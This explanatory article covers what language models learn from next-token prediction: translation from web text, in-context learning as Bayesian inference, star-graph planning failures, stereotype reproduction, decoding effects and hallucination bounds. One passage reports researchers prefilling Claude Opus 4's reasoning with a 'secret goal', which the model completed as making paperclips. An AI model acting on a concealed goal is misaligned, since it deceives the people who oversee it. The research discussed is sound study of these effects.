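# What language models learn from predicting text, beyond the tasks intended, including undesirable patterns

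## What a language model is trained to do, and what counts as learning more than that

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a passage, it outputs a probability for every possible next piece, and a better model assigns more probability to the piece that actually follows. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers first train on this one prediction problem, using an enormous body of text that comes mostly from the web. Although the text isn't labeled as lessons in skills such as French or arithmetic, the trained models can translate, answer questions and follow examples. As a result of the same training, they can also produce slurs and repeat myths.

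### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues report that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They built the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often appear next to each other, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several.

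Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". In a toy version with only four possible continuations, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. A model that predicts one token at a time also gives a probability to a whole document, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

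This training needs no labels because the right answer is whatever token comes next in the document. In ordinary supervised learning, someone has to attach the right answer to each example, such as by marking an email as spam or harmless. Researchers call next-token prediction self-supervised because its targets come from the text itself, which is also why the training sets can be so large.

The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. For a passage of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, it is

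L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the passage above continues with "all", that position contributes −log 0.44, or about 0.82 (using natural logarithms), compared with −log 0.08, or about 2.53, if it continues with "that". The contribution would be zero if the model had put all its probability on the right token. The gradient descent algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this for many batches of text.

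A regularity is any statistical pattern in text that helps a model predict text. Spelling and grammar are examples, and so is the tendency of "Virginia Woolf" to follow "'A Room of One's Own' was written by".

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses a broad body of general text. Dolma, an open English corpus that Jurafsky and Martin describe, contains three trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code, books and social media. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

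Many developers now end pretraining with a shorter stretch on selected text, which they call midtraining. *ReMiT* (2026) describes the data mixture shifting from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, falls quickly to near zero. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats midtraining as a separate stage bridging pretraining and post-training, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. It is simplest to count it as the last part of pretraining. Midtraining data often include text formatted as instructions and responses, so anyone testing a recent base model should bear in mind that it may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

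Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two steps. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with suitable responses, again using the cross-entropy loss. In preference alignment, people typically choose the better of two responses, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a score for its outputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists science problems, coding and being a helpful and honest assistant among the things this later stage teaches.

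A base model continues whatever passage it is given. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David gives her a lukewarm reference. No one asked the model to portray office rivalry, but this was a probable way for such a story to go.

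The same behaviour can be useful if the prompt makes the desired answer the probable continuation. After "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good model puts high probability on "Charles" and then on "Darwin". Researchers call this zero-shot use because the prompt contains only an instruction or cue. In few-shot use the prompt also includes a few solved examples, and any resulting improvement is called in-context learning because the model's weights don't change. Marks and colleagues mention that in 2021 Askell and colleagues made an early, rudimentary assistant this way, by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model was still only predicting text, but the samples made helpful text the most likely continuation.

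### How a web page can contain a task

Translation and question answering are tasks in the everyday sense, but it helps to have a definition that connects them to prediction. Radford and colleagues treat a task as a conditional probability distribution. A system that does one job estimates p(output | input), say the probability of each French sentence given an English one. A general system must do different things with the same input. A film review might call for a French version, a summary or the single word "negative". So the task has to join the input as part of the condition:

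p(output | input, task)

Some earlier systems built the task into the network, with separate components for separate jobs. A person can instead write the task down in ordinary language. A translation example then becomes one sequence of symbols, consisting of the words "translate to french" followed by an English text and its French translation.

Ordinary pages contain such sequences by accident. Radford and colleagues found this one in GPT-2's training set:

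> "I hate the word 'perfume,'" Burr says. "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'"

Burr was only complaining about a word, but the remark contains a translation example. The phrase "in French" gives the task, "perfume" is the input and "parfum" is the output. At the last word, the training loss is −log p("parfum" | everything before it), and the preceding text includes both the task and the input, so predicting the text there is the same problem as translating the word. Jurafsky and Martin point to other naturally occurring examples, such as lists of frequently asked questions and documents that include summaries.

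A sentence like Burr's shows only that the training text contains the problem. We need theory and tests to determine whether a model learns a general ability from many such sentences or just learns that "parfum" often appears near "perfume".

### What the loss specifies and what developers hope for

A language model's only formal task is prediction, so everything it learns from its text falls within that task. Learning to translate or to produce insults helps the model predict text where a translation or an insult comes next. Learning can be called "beyond the intended task" only in relation to what people had in mind for the model.

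Developers specify a body of text and a loss, but they hope the model will learn abilities that are useful beyond predicting text. Marks and colleagues say outright that AI developers "don't ultimately want predictive models" and pretrain them because accurate prediction requires factual knowledge, logical reasoning and much else. For instance, a model needs some version of the multiplication algorithm to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. Pachocki (2026) similarly holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

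A model learns more than its developers specified when it becomes able to do something that nobody labelled or set as a separate target. The developers may still expect this to happen. Radford and colleagues wanted large and varied training text because it would contain many natural demonstrations of tasks, and they hoped the model would learn to translate without specifying translation as a target. Presumably nobody hoped for the insults, but they also count as learning more than was specified, because nobody set them as a target either.

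The loss is also a poor guide to which of these things a model has learned. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) pointed out that developers can forecast a large model's overall loss quite well, but not its specific capabilities and outputs. OpenAI recently published loss figures for 13 of its base models on unseen code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, observes that the loss still correlates well with how capable the models seem in use, but stresses that it measures next-token prediction and not success at solving tasks. Because the loss is an average over every token in the test text, it doesn't show whether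 a fall came from better guesses at variable names or from better predictions of what a program has to do next.

### Undesirable regularities

The training formula has no term for truth, fairness or privacy. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of sentences a model might learn from include "The square root of 4 is 2" and "The professor said that he". The computation at the final word is the same for both. The first could teach a little mathematics, and the second, if the model meets many like it, could teach an association between professors and men.

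A regularity is undesirable if learning it lowers the training loss but developers or the public do not want the model to reproduce it. Whether learning it lowers the loss is a fact about the text and the model, but people will disagree about which regularities are unwanted, because that is a judgement.

Developers use judgement in choosing the training text. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", a rough count of approving votes, which left slightly over 8 million documents. For C4, a later web corpus, developers used a blocklist to remove sentences with offensive words. Jurafsky and Martin call quality and safety filtering subjective. Every token that passes the filters counts equally in the average, whether it comes from a racist joke or an encyclopaedia.

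The unwanted patterns differ in what the training text has to contain for a model to learn them. In the simplest case, people write abuse and a model learns to produce more of it. Jurafsky and Martin cite work by Gehman and colleagues in which even harmless prompts led models to produce hate speech. Models learn repeated falsehoods in much the same way. Many people have written that humans use only a tenth of their brains, so a model can often predict text well by repeating the myth, even where it would be a wrong answer. Memorised private text is a narrower case, because the pattern may be a single string. A model can learn the exact sequence of a person's name, address and phone number from a page, and researchers have extracted such details from trained models.

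A language model can learn a stereotyped association from sentences that are each unobjectionable, such as one that begins "The professor said that he" and is about a particular man. If "he" follows "professor" far more often than "she" does in the training text, the model will favour "he" for a professor about whom the prompt gives no information.

Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) argue in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* that a model trained on a finite amount of error-free text will still generally produce some false statements. Their main example is birthdays. Learning that a date follows "was born on" lowers the loss, even if the model has not learned which date belongs to which person, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. They distinguish inventing a fact from repeating other people's mistakes. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4, when asked what "PGGB" stands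 for, answered "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist. That model had gone through post-training, so the answer illustrates this kind of error but does not show which stage of training caused it.

A shortcut is a regularity that usually gives the right token for the wrong reason. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who receives his injured son refuses to operate on "my son." The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Chatbots have given that answer even to altered versions where it no longer fits. The familiar wording is a strong cue for "mother" in text that people have written, but it fails when someone changes the story.

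The last kind is a script for how an AI behaves. Fiction and commentary contain many AIs with hidden plans, and one stock example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its "secret goal". The model completed the sentence by saying the goal was to make paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and conclude that the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining text. That seems right to a point, but the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the result is good evidence that the model could draw on the script and rather weak evidence about what it would do unprompted.

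### Knowledge of bad content that someone needs

Some regularities, such as those in how slurs are used, do not belong on only one side. A content moderator has to recognise slurs, including new and misspelt ones, and tell an attack from a quotation or a complaint about an attack. In the notation above, moderation is also a task, with a post as the input and a verdict such as "abusive" or "acceptable" as the output. A model trained on text without slurs would be bad at this task.

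Jurafsky and Martin report a finding by Longpre and colleagues that models trained on text with toxic material filtered out were somewhat less toxic, but also worse at detecting toxicity. Toxicity classifiers also wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English, so a developer who relies on them removes some of those speakers' ordinary language along with the abuse.

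Developers object to a particular use of a model's knowledge of slurs. They want the model to assign a very low probability to a slur after a harmless question, and a high probability to the word "abusive" after a post that uses the slur to attack someone. These are different conditional probabilities, and it is mathematically possible for a model to get both right. But the same training sentences help teach both, so deleting them to change the first can also make the model worse at the second.

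## Theory: why predicting text can teach tasks

Burr's remark about "parfum" contains a translation problem, but a model could in principle get such words wrong and still predict most English pages well. Radford and colleagues gave a short argument for expecting a model to learn the task anyway:

1. A person can write a task, an input and the right output as one sequence of tokens.
2. Supervised training on the task lowers the cross-entropy loss on the output tokens. Next-token prediction lowers the same loss on all the tokens, which include the output.
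3. So a model with the lowest possible loss on the whole sequence also has the lowest possible loss on the output.

The last step works because the best prediction at one position doesn't rule out the best prediction at another. Not every average is like this, since a student with limited time may get the best average mark by neglecting one subject. Suppose a passage continues with "parfum" 90% of the time and with one other word 10% of the time. A model that gives "parfum" probability q has an expected loss of −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.9. The true probabilities likewise give the lowest expected loss at every other position, so a model flexible enough to match them all minimises every term at once. A smaller model may, like the student, get a lower average loss by doing worse on translation and better on something common.

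Even an ideal predictor only matches the distribution of answers in its training text. If one in ten translations in that text is wrong, the predictor puts a tenth of its probability on wrong translations.

### Where the argument can break down

Radford and colleagues called this a "slightly toy setting" and thought the practical difficulty was whether training would converge. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. None of the four sizes of GPT-2 had converged. They all still underfit the training text, and their predictions on held-out pages were still improving with more training.

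A model whose loss is close to the optimum may still do badly on a rare task. Suppose its average loss is ε above the minimum, and the answers to some task make up a fraction f of all tokens. Since no position can have an expected loss below its own minimum, the average excess loss on the answer tokens is at most ε/f. With ε = 0.01 and one answer token in 100,000, that limit is 1,000 per token. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's whole vocabulary gives a loss of only about 10.8, so the limit allows even a model that guesses the answers at random. Mathematically, a model could predict English almost perfectly and have learned no French. Whether a real model ends up like that depends on what gradient descent finds, which the shared-optimum argument doesn't cover.

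The training text also has to contain examples of the task. Besides Burr's remark, Radford and colleagues list a politician's French post followed by "which translates as" and an English version, and a French sentence with its translation in square brackets. This variety presumably helps, because a model can't predict all of these translations from one stock phrase. The quality of the examples is uneven, and one of them, "As-tu aller au cinéma?", isn't correct French. The argument doesn't establish how many demonstrations are enough, so researchers have to find out by removing such passages and training again.

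Finally, the prompt has to resemble the training text. The training loss constrains a model's probabilities only for the kinds of passage that occur in training, and few-shot prompts are unusual passages. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. But a biography normally goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and almost never jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so it isn't obvious why training on biographies should prepare a model for this list.

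### In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

Xie and colleagues' answer starts from the fact that real documents hang together. Someone writing a biography keeps writing a biography, so a good predictor has to work out from the opening lines what kind of document it is in. They call this hidden property a concept. A model that predicts well behaves as if it had a probability for each concept and averaged over them:

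p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts (it becomes an integral if they vary continuously). The examples in a prompt change the second factor. This is Bayesian inference: each concept starts with a prior probability and gains or loses according to how well it predicted what came next.

Take a model with two concepts, "copy" with a prior of 0.9 and "translate" with a prior of 0.1. The prompt pairs English words with French ones. Each pair has a probability of 0.01 under "copy" and 0.5 under "translate". After one pair,

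p(translate | prompt) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85

After two pairs, the probability of "translate" is 0.025 / 0.02509, or more than 0.99. The model now behaves as a translator, although its weights haven't changed. Each pair multiplies the odds in favour of "translate" by 50, so even a concept with a prior of one in a million would reach about 0.86 after four pairs. This may be why a few examples can bring out a concept that is very rare in the training text. The arithmetic is the same for unwanted concepts, so a prompt made of insults raises the probability of an abusive writer.

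Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for artificial documents. Each document has a concept that sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. The awkward joins between examples in a prompt act as noise. As the number of examples grows, the model's top prediction becomes optimal, as long as each example provides more information to distinguish the right concept from the others than the joins can obscure. Longer examples also help, because the inputs themselves carry information about the concept.

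In experiments on small synthetic data of this kind, both transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned in context. Xie and colleagues removed the concept structure from the data and found that in-context learning depended on it. They also found that larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which their theory does not explain.

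Xie and colleagues' proof accounts for the strange prompts, but it assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of the concepts behind the training documents.

### Tasks seen in training and new ones

In-context learning is a kind of retrieval if it only selects among tasks from training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied when a model goes beyond retrieval. They trained small transformers on three artificial problems: drawing balls from urns, fitting linear functions and classifying items. For each problem, they drew a fixed number of tasks from a broader distribution and trained only on those. They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that every new sequence comes from one of the training tasks. The generalising predictor assumes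 only that the task comes from the broader distribution.

For example, suppose training used two equally common urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 90%, and a new sequence has five red balls and five blue. The memorising predictor calculates that the 20% urn is much more likely, and puts the probability that the next ball is red at about 0.24. The generalising predictor uses the counts and gives 0.5. The memorising predictor does better on the training urns, but it can be badly wrong on a new urn.

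Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and networks trained on many tasks behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, the network generalised first and slid into memorising as training went on. They account for this with a trade-off:

log odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · (loss saved by memorising) − (extra complexity of memorising)

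Here N is the amount of training, and γ and α are fitted constants. Early in training, the complexity term dominates, so the network favours the simpler, general solution. As N grows, the saving in loss counts for more, and the network switches to memorising. With many tasks there is more to memorise and less to gain from it, so the switch happens much later, and if the two predictors become close enough it may never happen. With three fitted numbers, this formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, explaining on average 97% of the variance in the linear problem. Wider networks memorised more.

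This gives a reason to expect varied text to teach general abilities, as Radford and colleagues hoped when they collected it. It also gives a reason to expect the opposite for any narrow topic where the text has only a few patterns to store. But the networks were trained on simple problems about urns and lines, where two predictors account for nearly all the behaviour, and web text surely allows many more.

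Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, drop the assumption of an exact fit and bound the error that remains after finite training. They split the error into two parts:

expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor. The bound on this gap shrinks with more training prompts and, up to a point, with longer ones. The posterior variance is the uncertainty an ideal predictor would still have after seeing the examples. Uncertainty about the type of task vanishes exponentially fast as examples accumulate, much as each pair cut the odds of "copy" fiftyfold. Uncertainty about the particular task remains, such as which line the points lie on. If the inputs in a prompt differ from those in training, the bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the distance between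 the two input distributions.

Wakayama and Suzuki still assume that training finds the weights with the lowest training error. They also study a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, so the order of the examples can't affect it.

### Bayesian only on average

Changing the order of the examples often changes a language model's answer, but it would not change an exact Bayesian predictor's answer if the examples were independent draws from one task. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raised a related objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using the martingale property. Roughly, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more observation. According to the summary in *AutoElicit* (2024), they gave evidence that language models violate this property and concluded that in-context learning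 is not Bayesian.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept the violations and measure how much they worsen predictions. They gave Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights 256 random zeros and ones, then compared each model's next prediction with the exact Bayesian one. The models' losses were higher by 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. (To avoid infinite losses, the researchers had mixed a 1% share of uniform guessing into the models' probabilities.) The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially when there were few examples. They also prove that the average loss from using one arbitrary order of the examples equals the loss of the order-averaged prediction plus a nonnegative penalty for order sensitivity.

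So the objection shows that a transformer is not an exact Bayesian reasoner, but in these simple problems it still predicts about as well as one. The losses were already higher when the models had to continue a noisy linear relationship, at 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 after 100. Nobody can write down the exact Bayesian answer for translating a paragraph, so for ordinary tasks the account is more of a guide than a tested theory.

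### A plan that training leaves unlearned

All these theories assume that training gets close to the best predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a simple task on which this assumption fails.

Bachmann and Nagarajan worry that a model may never learn to predict the right token. This differs from the more familiar complaint that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer contains a mistake more than 86% of the time. But a model with that problem has still learned to predict each token well, and a program that checks its output and retries could correct the mistakes.

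Their task uses a star graph, in which several separate arms lead out from one central node. The model sees a shuffled list of the connections, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path. Here is a small case with two arms:

- Connections: 40→27, 12→8, 5→40, 8→3, 5→12, 27→9
- Start 5, goal 3
- Answer: 5, 12, 8, 3

The easy way to solve it is backwards. Only 8 leads to 3, only 12 leads to 8, and 12 is next to the start. Training goes wrong as follows:

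1. When the model predicts each token of the answer, its input includes all the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing.
2. To predict 8, the model therefore already has 12 in its input. It can look up the one connection that leaves 12 and ignore the goal. The same lookup gives 3 from 8.
3. These lookups are easy, so the model learns them early, and the loss on those tokens falls to almost nothing. They no longer push the model to learn the backward method.
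4. Only the choice of 12 over 40 is left to teach it. That choice comes out right only if every step of the backward trace is right, so a half-learned trace earns no reduction in loss. If the network could try C different operations at each of l steps, it would have to search through C^l combinations.
5. The model settles for giving each neighbour of the start an equal chance, and memorises the training graphs.

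Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they were right about as often as if they had picked an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end nearly every time on most graphs, whether or not it led to the goal.

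Two changes to the training confirmed the explanation. When the answer was written backwards from the goal, which made every token a simple lookup, even models trained from scratch solved the task. When the researchers replaced the correct earlier tokens with uninformative ones, most models couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task properly. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but didn't test, that the same problem arises in stories, where a writer must settle the backstory before writing the conflict it explains.

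### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a popular remedy, and DeepSeek-V3 is one prominent model trained with it. At each position, k separate outputs predict the next k tokens from the same preceding text:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ (1/k) · Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), with m running from 1 to k

In the example, a model predicting two tokens ahead from the start has to produce 8 before it has been given 12, so the forward lookup doesn't work. But 8 is the only node that leads directly to the goal, so the model can find it by going one step back from the goal, and then find 12 by going back one more.

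Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting two tokens gave 100% accuracy after half a million examples, while next-token prediction stayed at 50%. They proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra output sends a separate training signal to the first layer, which learns to attend to the goal, and the second layer then finds the node before the goal. The model still writes one token at a time, so the gain comes entirely from training. They also tried binary trees, which branch at every node, so the lookup shortcut no longer works. Next-token prediction did begin to learn there, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so the shortcut can't fully explain the difference. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 10% with one predicted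 token to 87% with seven, but on an arithmetic game it rose only from 60% to 65%.

Other results are mixed. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction with four outputs failed on graphs with five arms of length five, and only training the model to predict the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), the two-token method got worse as the graphs grew, though it regained its lead at 300 nodes with a wider network. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several such methods made ordinary next-token prediction significantly worse.

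Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, inserted extra tokens during training, each of which had to predict a token further ahead. GPT-2 Large trained this way solved several kinds of star graph. Scores on school mathematics problems rose modestly, from 38.9% to 42.1% for Google's Gemma 2B and from 66.4% to 67.9% for the larger Llama 3 8B.

Training a model to predict more than one token ahead can also teach it something false. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. With two-token prediction, training also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data, because C and D both lead to E. Zhong and colleagues reduced such errors by also training the model's internal predictions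 to match the states it later reaches.

### The objective or the training

The star graph is consistent with the shared-optimum argument. In the two-arm example, guessing the first step gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, while a correct plan gives a loss of zero, so the optimum of the next-token loss is a model that solves the task. Training fails to reach that optimum because the loss gives gradient descent almost no guidance towards it. Changing the objective is one way to fix this.

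Another way is to keep next-token prediction and change the data. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) made the task learnable on small graphs this way. Hiding or corrupting some of the earlier answer tokens worked, as did mixing arms of different lengths or sometimes naming a node partway along the arm as the target. The last two methods leave the Clever Hans lookup available, so blocking it isn't essential. Frydenlund argues that the model needs easier versions of the same problem, from which it can build up the full trace. None of these methods kept working as the graphs grew.

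In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far a model gets without such help. They asked only for the first step, so there were no later tokens to look up, and trained each model on a single length of arm. A small transformer discovered plans of up to three steps, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported complete failure. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached only five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven from examples in the prompt, with its written reasoning turned off. Models trained on five-step problems could also solve some eight-step ones, so they could carry out longer plans than they could discover. Xu and colleagues also cite a study by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps when the training data mixed short problems with long ones.

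The limit applies to planning that the model does internally before it writes a token. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward trace before answering, and after only 20 training updates the models solved graphs that needed twenty steps. Writing out the trace made each step a next token with its own loss. The same thing happens when a web page shows the working of a problem as well as the answer.

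## Theory: why the same objective reproduces bias and error

The shared-optimum argument explains how web pages could teach a model to translate, but nothing in it depends on translation being useful. It works the same way for a stereotype. Suppose the training text contains many sentences about nurses, and that when nothing earlier reveals the nurse's sex, the next word is "she" 80 times in 100 and "he" 20 times. If a model gives "she" probability q and "he" the rest, its expected loss at that word is

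−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, which give the loss in units called nats, three possible models compare as follows:

| Probability of "she" | Expected loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.429 |

A model's loss rises if it removes the skew or exaggerates it. The model at 0.99 has the highest loss because each of the 20 sentences with "he" adds 4.6 nats to its total.

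The same holds for any number of possible next tokens. If p is a token's frequency in the text after a given context and q is the model's probability for it,

expected loss = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

The first sum is the entropy of the text, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p for every token and positive otherwise. The reason p is 0.8 makes no difference. Perhaps 80% of nurses are women, or people write more about female nurses, or writers assume a nurse is a woman. If half of all nurses were men and writers used "she" 80 times in 100, the best prediction would still be 0.8.

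The training pressure is weak near the minimum, though. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.75 has a loss only 0.007 nats above the minimum, so a developer could remove a little of the skew with almost no increase in loss. The theory identifies the probabilities that training pushes towards, but only tests of base models can show how close the models get to them.

### How decoding turns 80% into 100%

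A program that draws each token according to the model's probabilities would write "she" in about 80 of 100 such sentences. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, would write "she" in all 100. Many programs use something in between, a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens become

(p₁/p₂)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the odds stay at 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 they become 16 to 1, so "she" appears 94% of the time, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. The model's weights don't change. Even a near-tie can become a strong preference this way. *SPAGBias* (2026) reports this for a chatbot that gave almost equal probabilities to answers meaning a man and a woman.

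In practice the effect varies. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that, when no earlier pronoun had primed the model, GPT-OSS-20B's pronoun choices followed cultural stereotypes less closely at higher temperatures. But in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write stories about people in 60 occupations, and greedy decoding raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. The pronoun example would suggest a bigger increase. The model was probably already nearly certain in many of the stories. The overall share can also hide changes in opposite directions, because greedy decoding makes mostly male occupations more male.

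Older studies disagree about whether greedy decoding makes text more biased. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found disproportionately higher bias ratios for GPT-2 under greedy decoding. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) found that greedy decoding was among the least biased methods on several scores, but warned that the low diversity of greedy text could confound the comparison. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that settings that produced more diverse text also produced more negative text. Some of the disagreement may come from what the scores count, since greedy decoding could produce fewer hostile sentences and still leave the minority out of more stories.

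Sampling at T = 1 can still distort a model's probabilities if the model doesn't write from left to right. LLaDA, a diffusion language model, starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. Its default program draws a token for every blank and keeps the draws with the highest probability, so it is more likely to discard a minority pronoun and draw again. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the majority option by about 2.3, which turns a 40% option into a 22% one. The order of filling also matters. In one set of stories, LLaDA put 66% of its probability on a female manager, but the default program wrote a woman in only 21% of them. Favouring the majority would have raised that share, so it can't explain the drop. The researchers found that filling in the most confident words first tends to create a context that leans male before the program settles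 on a pronoun.

Choosing the most likely token can also make text more accurate. *Transcendence* (2024) describes low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts whose work a model imitates. If 80% of writers spell a word correctly and the others misspell it in various ways, greedy decoding spells it correctly every time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds the condition that the experts' errors be uncorrelated. A popular myth fails that condition because many people make the same mistake, so low-temperature sampling can reproduce the myth.

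### False statements from error-free text

The unwanted outputs described so far all come from something in the text. Models can also produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, without any such source, as when they invent a person's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often a model makes errors of this kind.

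The proof connects writing true statements to the easier problem of recognising them:

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text comes entirely from V.
2. Make up a test. Half of its items come from the same distribution as the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The problem is to say which items are valid, so the researchers call it Is-It-Valid.
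3. Use the language model as the test-taker. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
4. Suppose it wrongly accepts an error. Then it would also write that error with a probability above 1/|E|.
5. Suppose it wrongly rejects valid statements. Then it gives each of them very little probability. If its probabilities are calibrated, a matching amount of probability has to lie on statements below the threshold. Since there are many more errors than valid statements, nearly all of it lies on errors.

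Adding up the two kinds of mistake gives

error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half of the test. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

If one person's birthday is missing from the training text, the best a model can do, ignoring leap years, is give each date a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, so its misclassification rate is one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 (99.73%), and the actual error rate is 364/365 (also 99.73%).

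### Why the loss favours calibration

The last correction term, δ, measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. The proof needs a weaker condition, which involves only the total for all statements to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives these statements and their total frequency in the training distribution.

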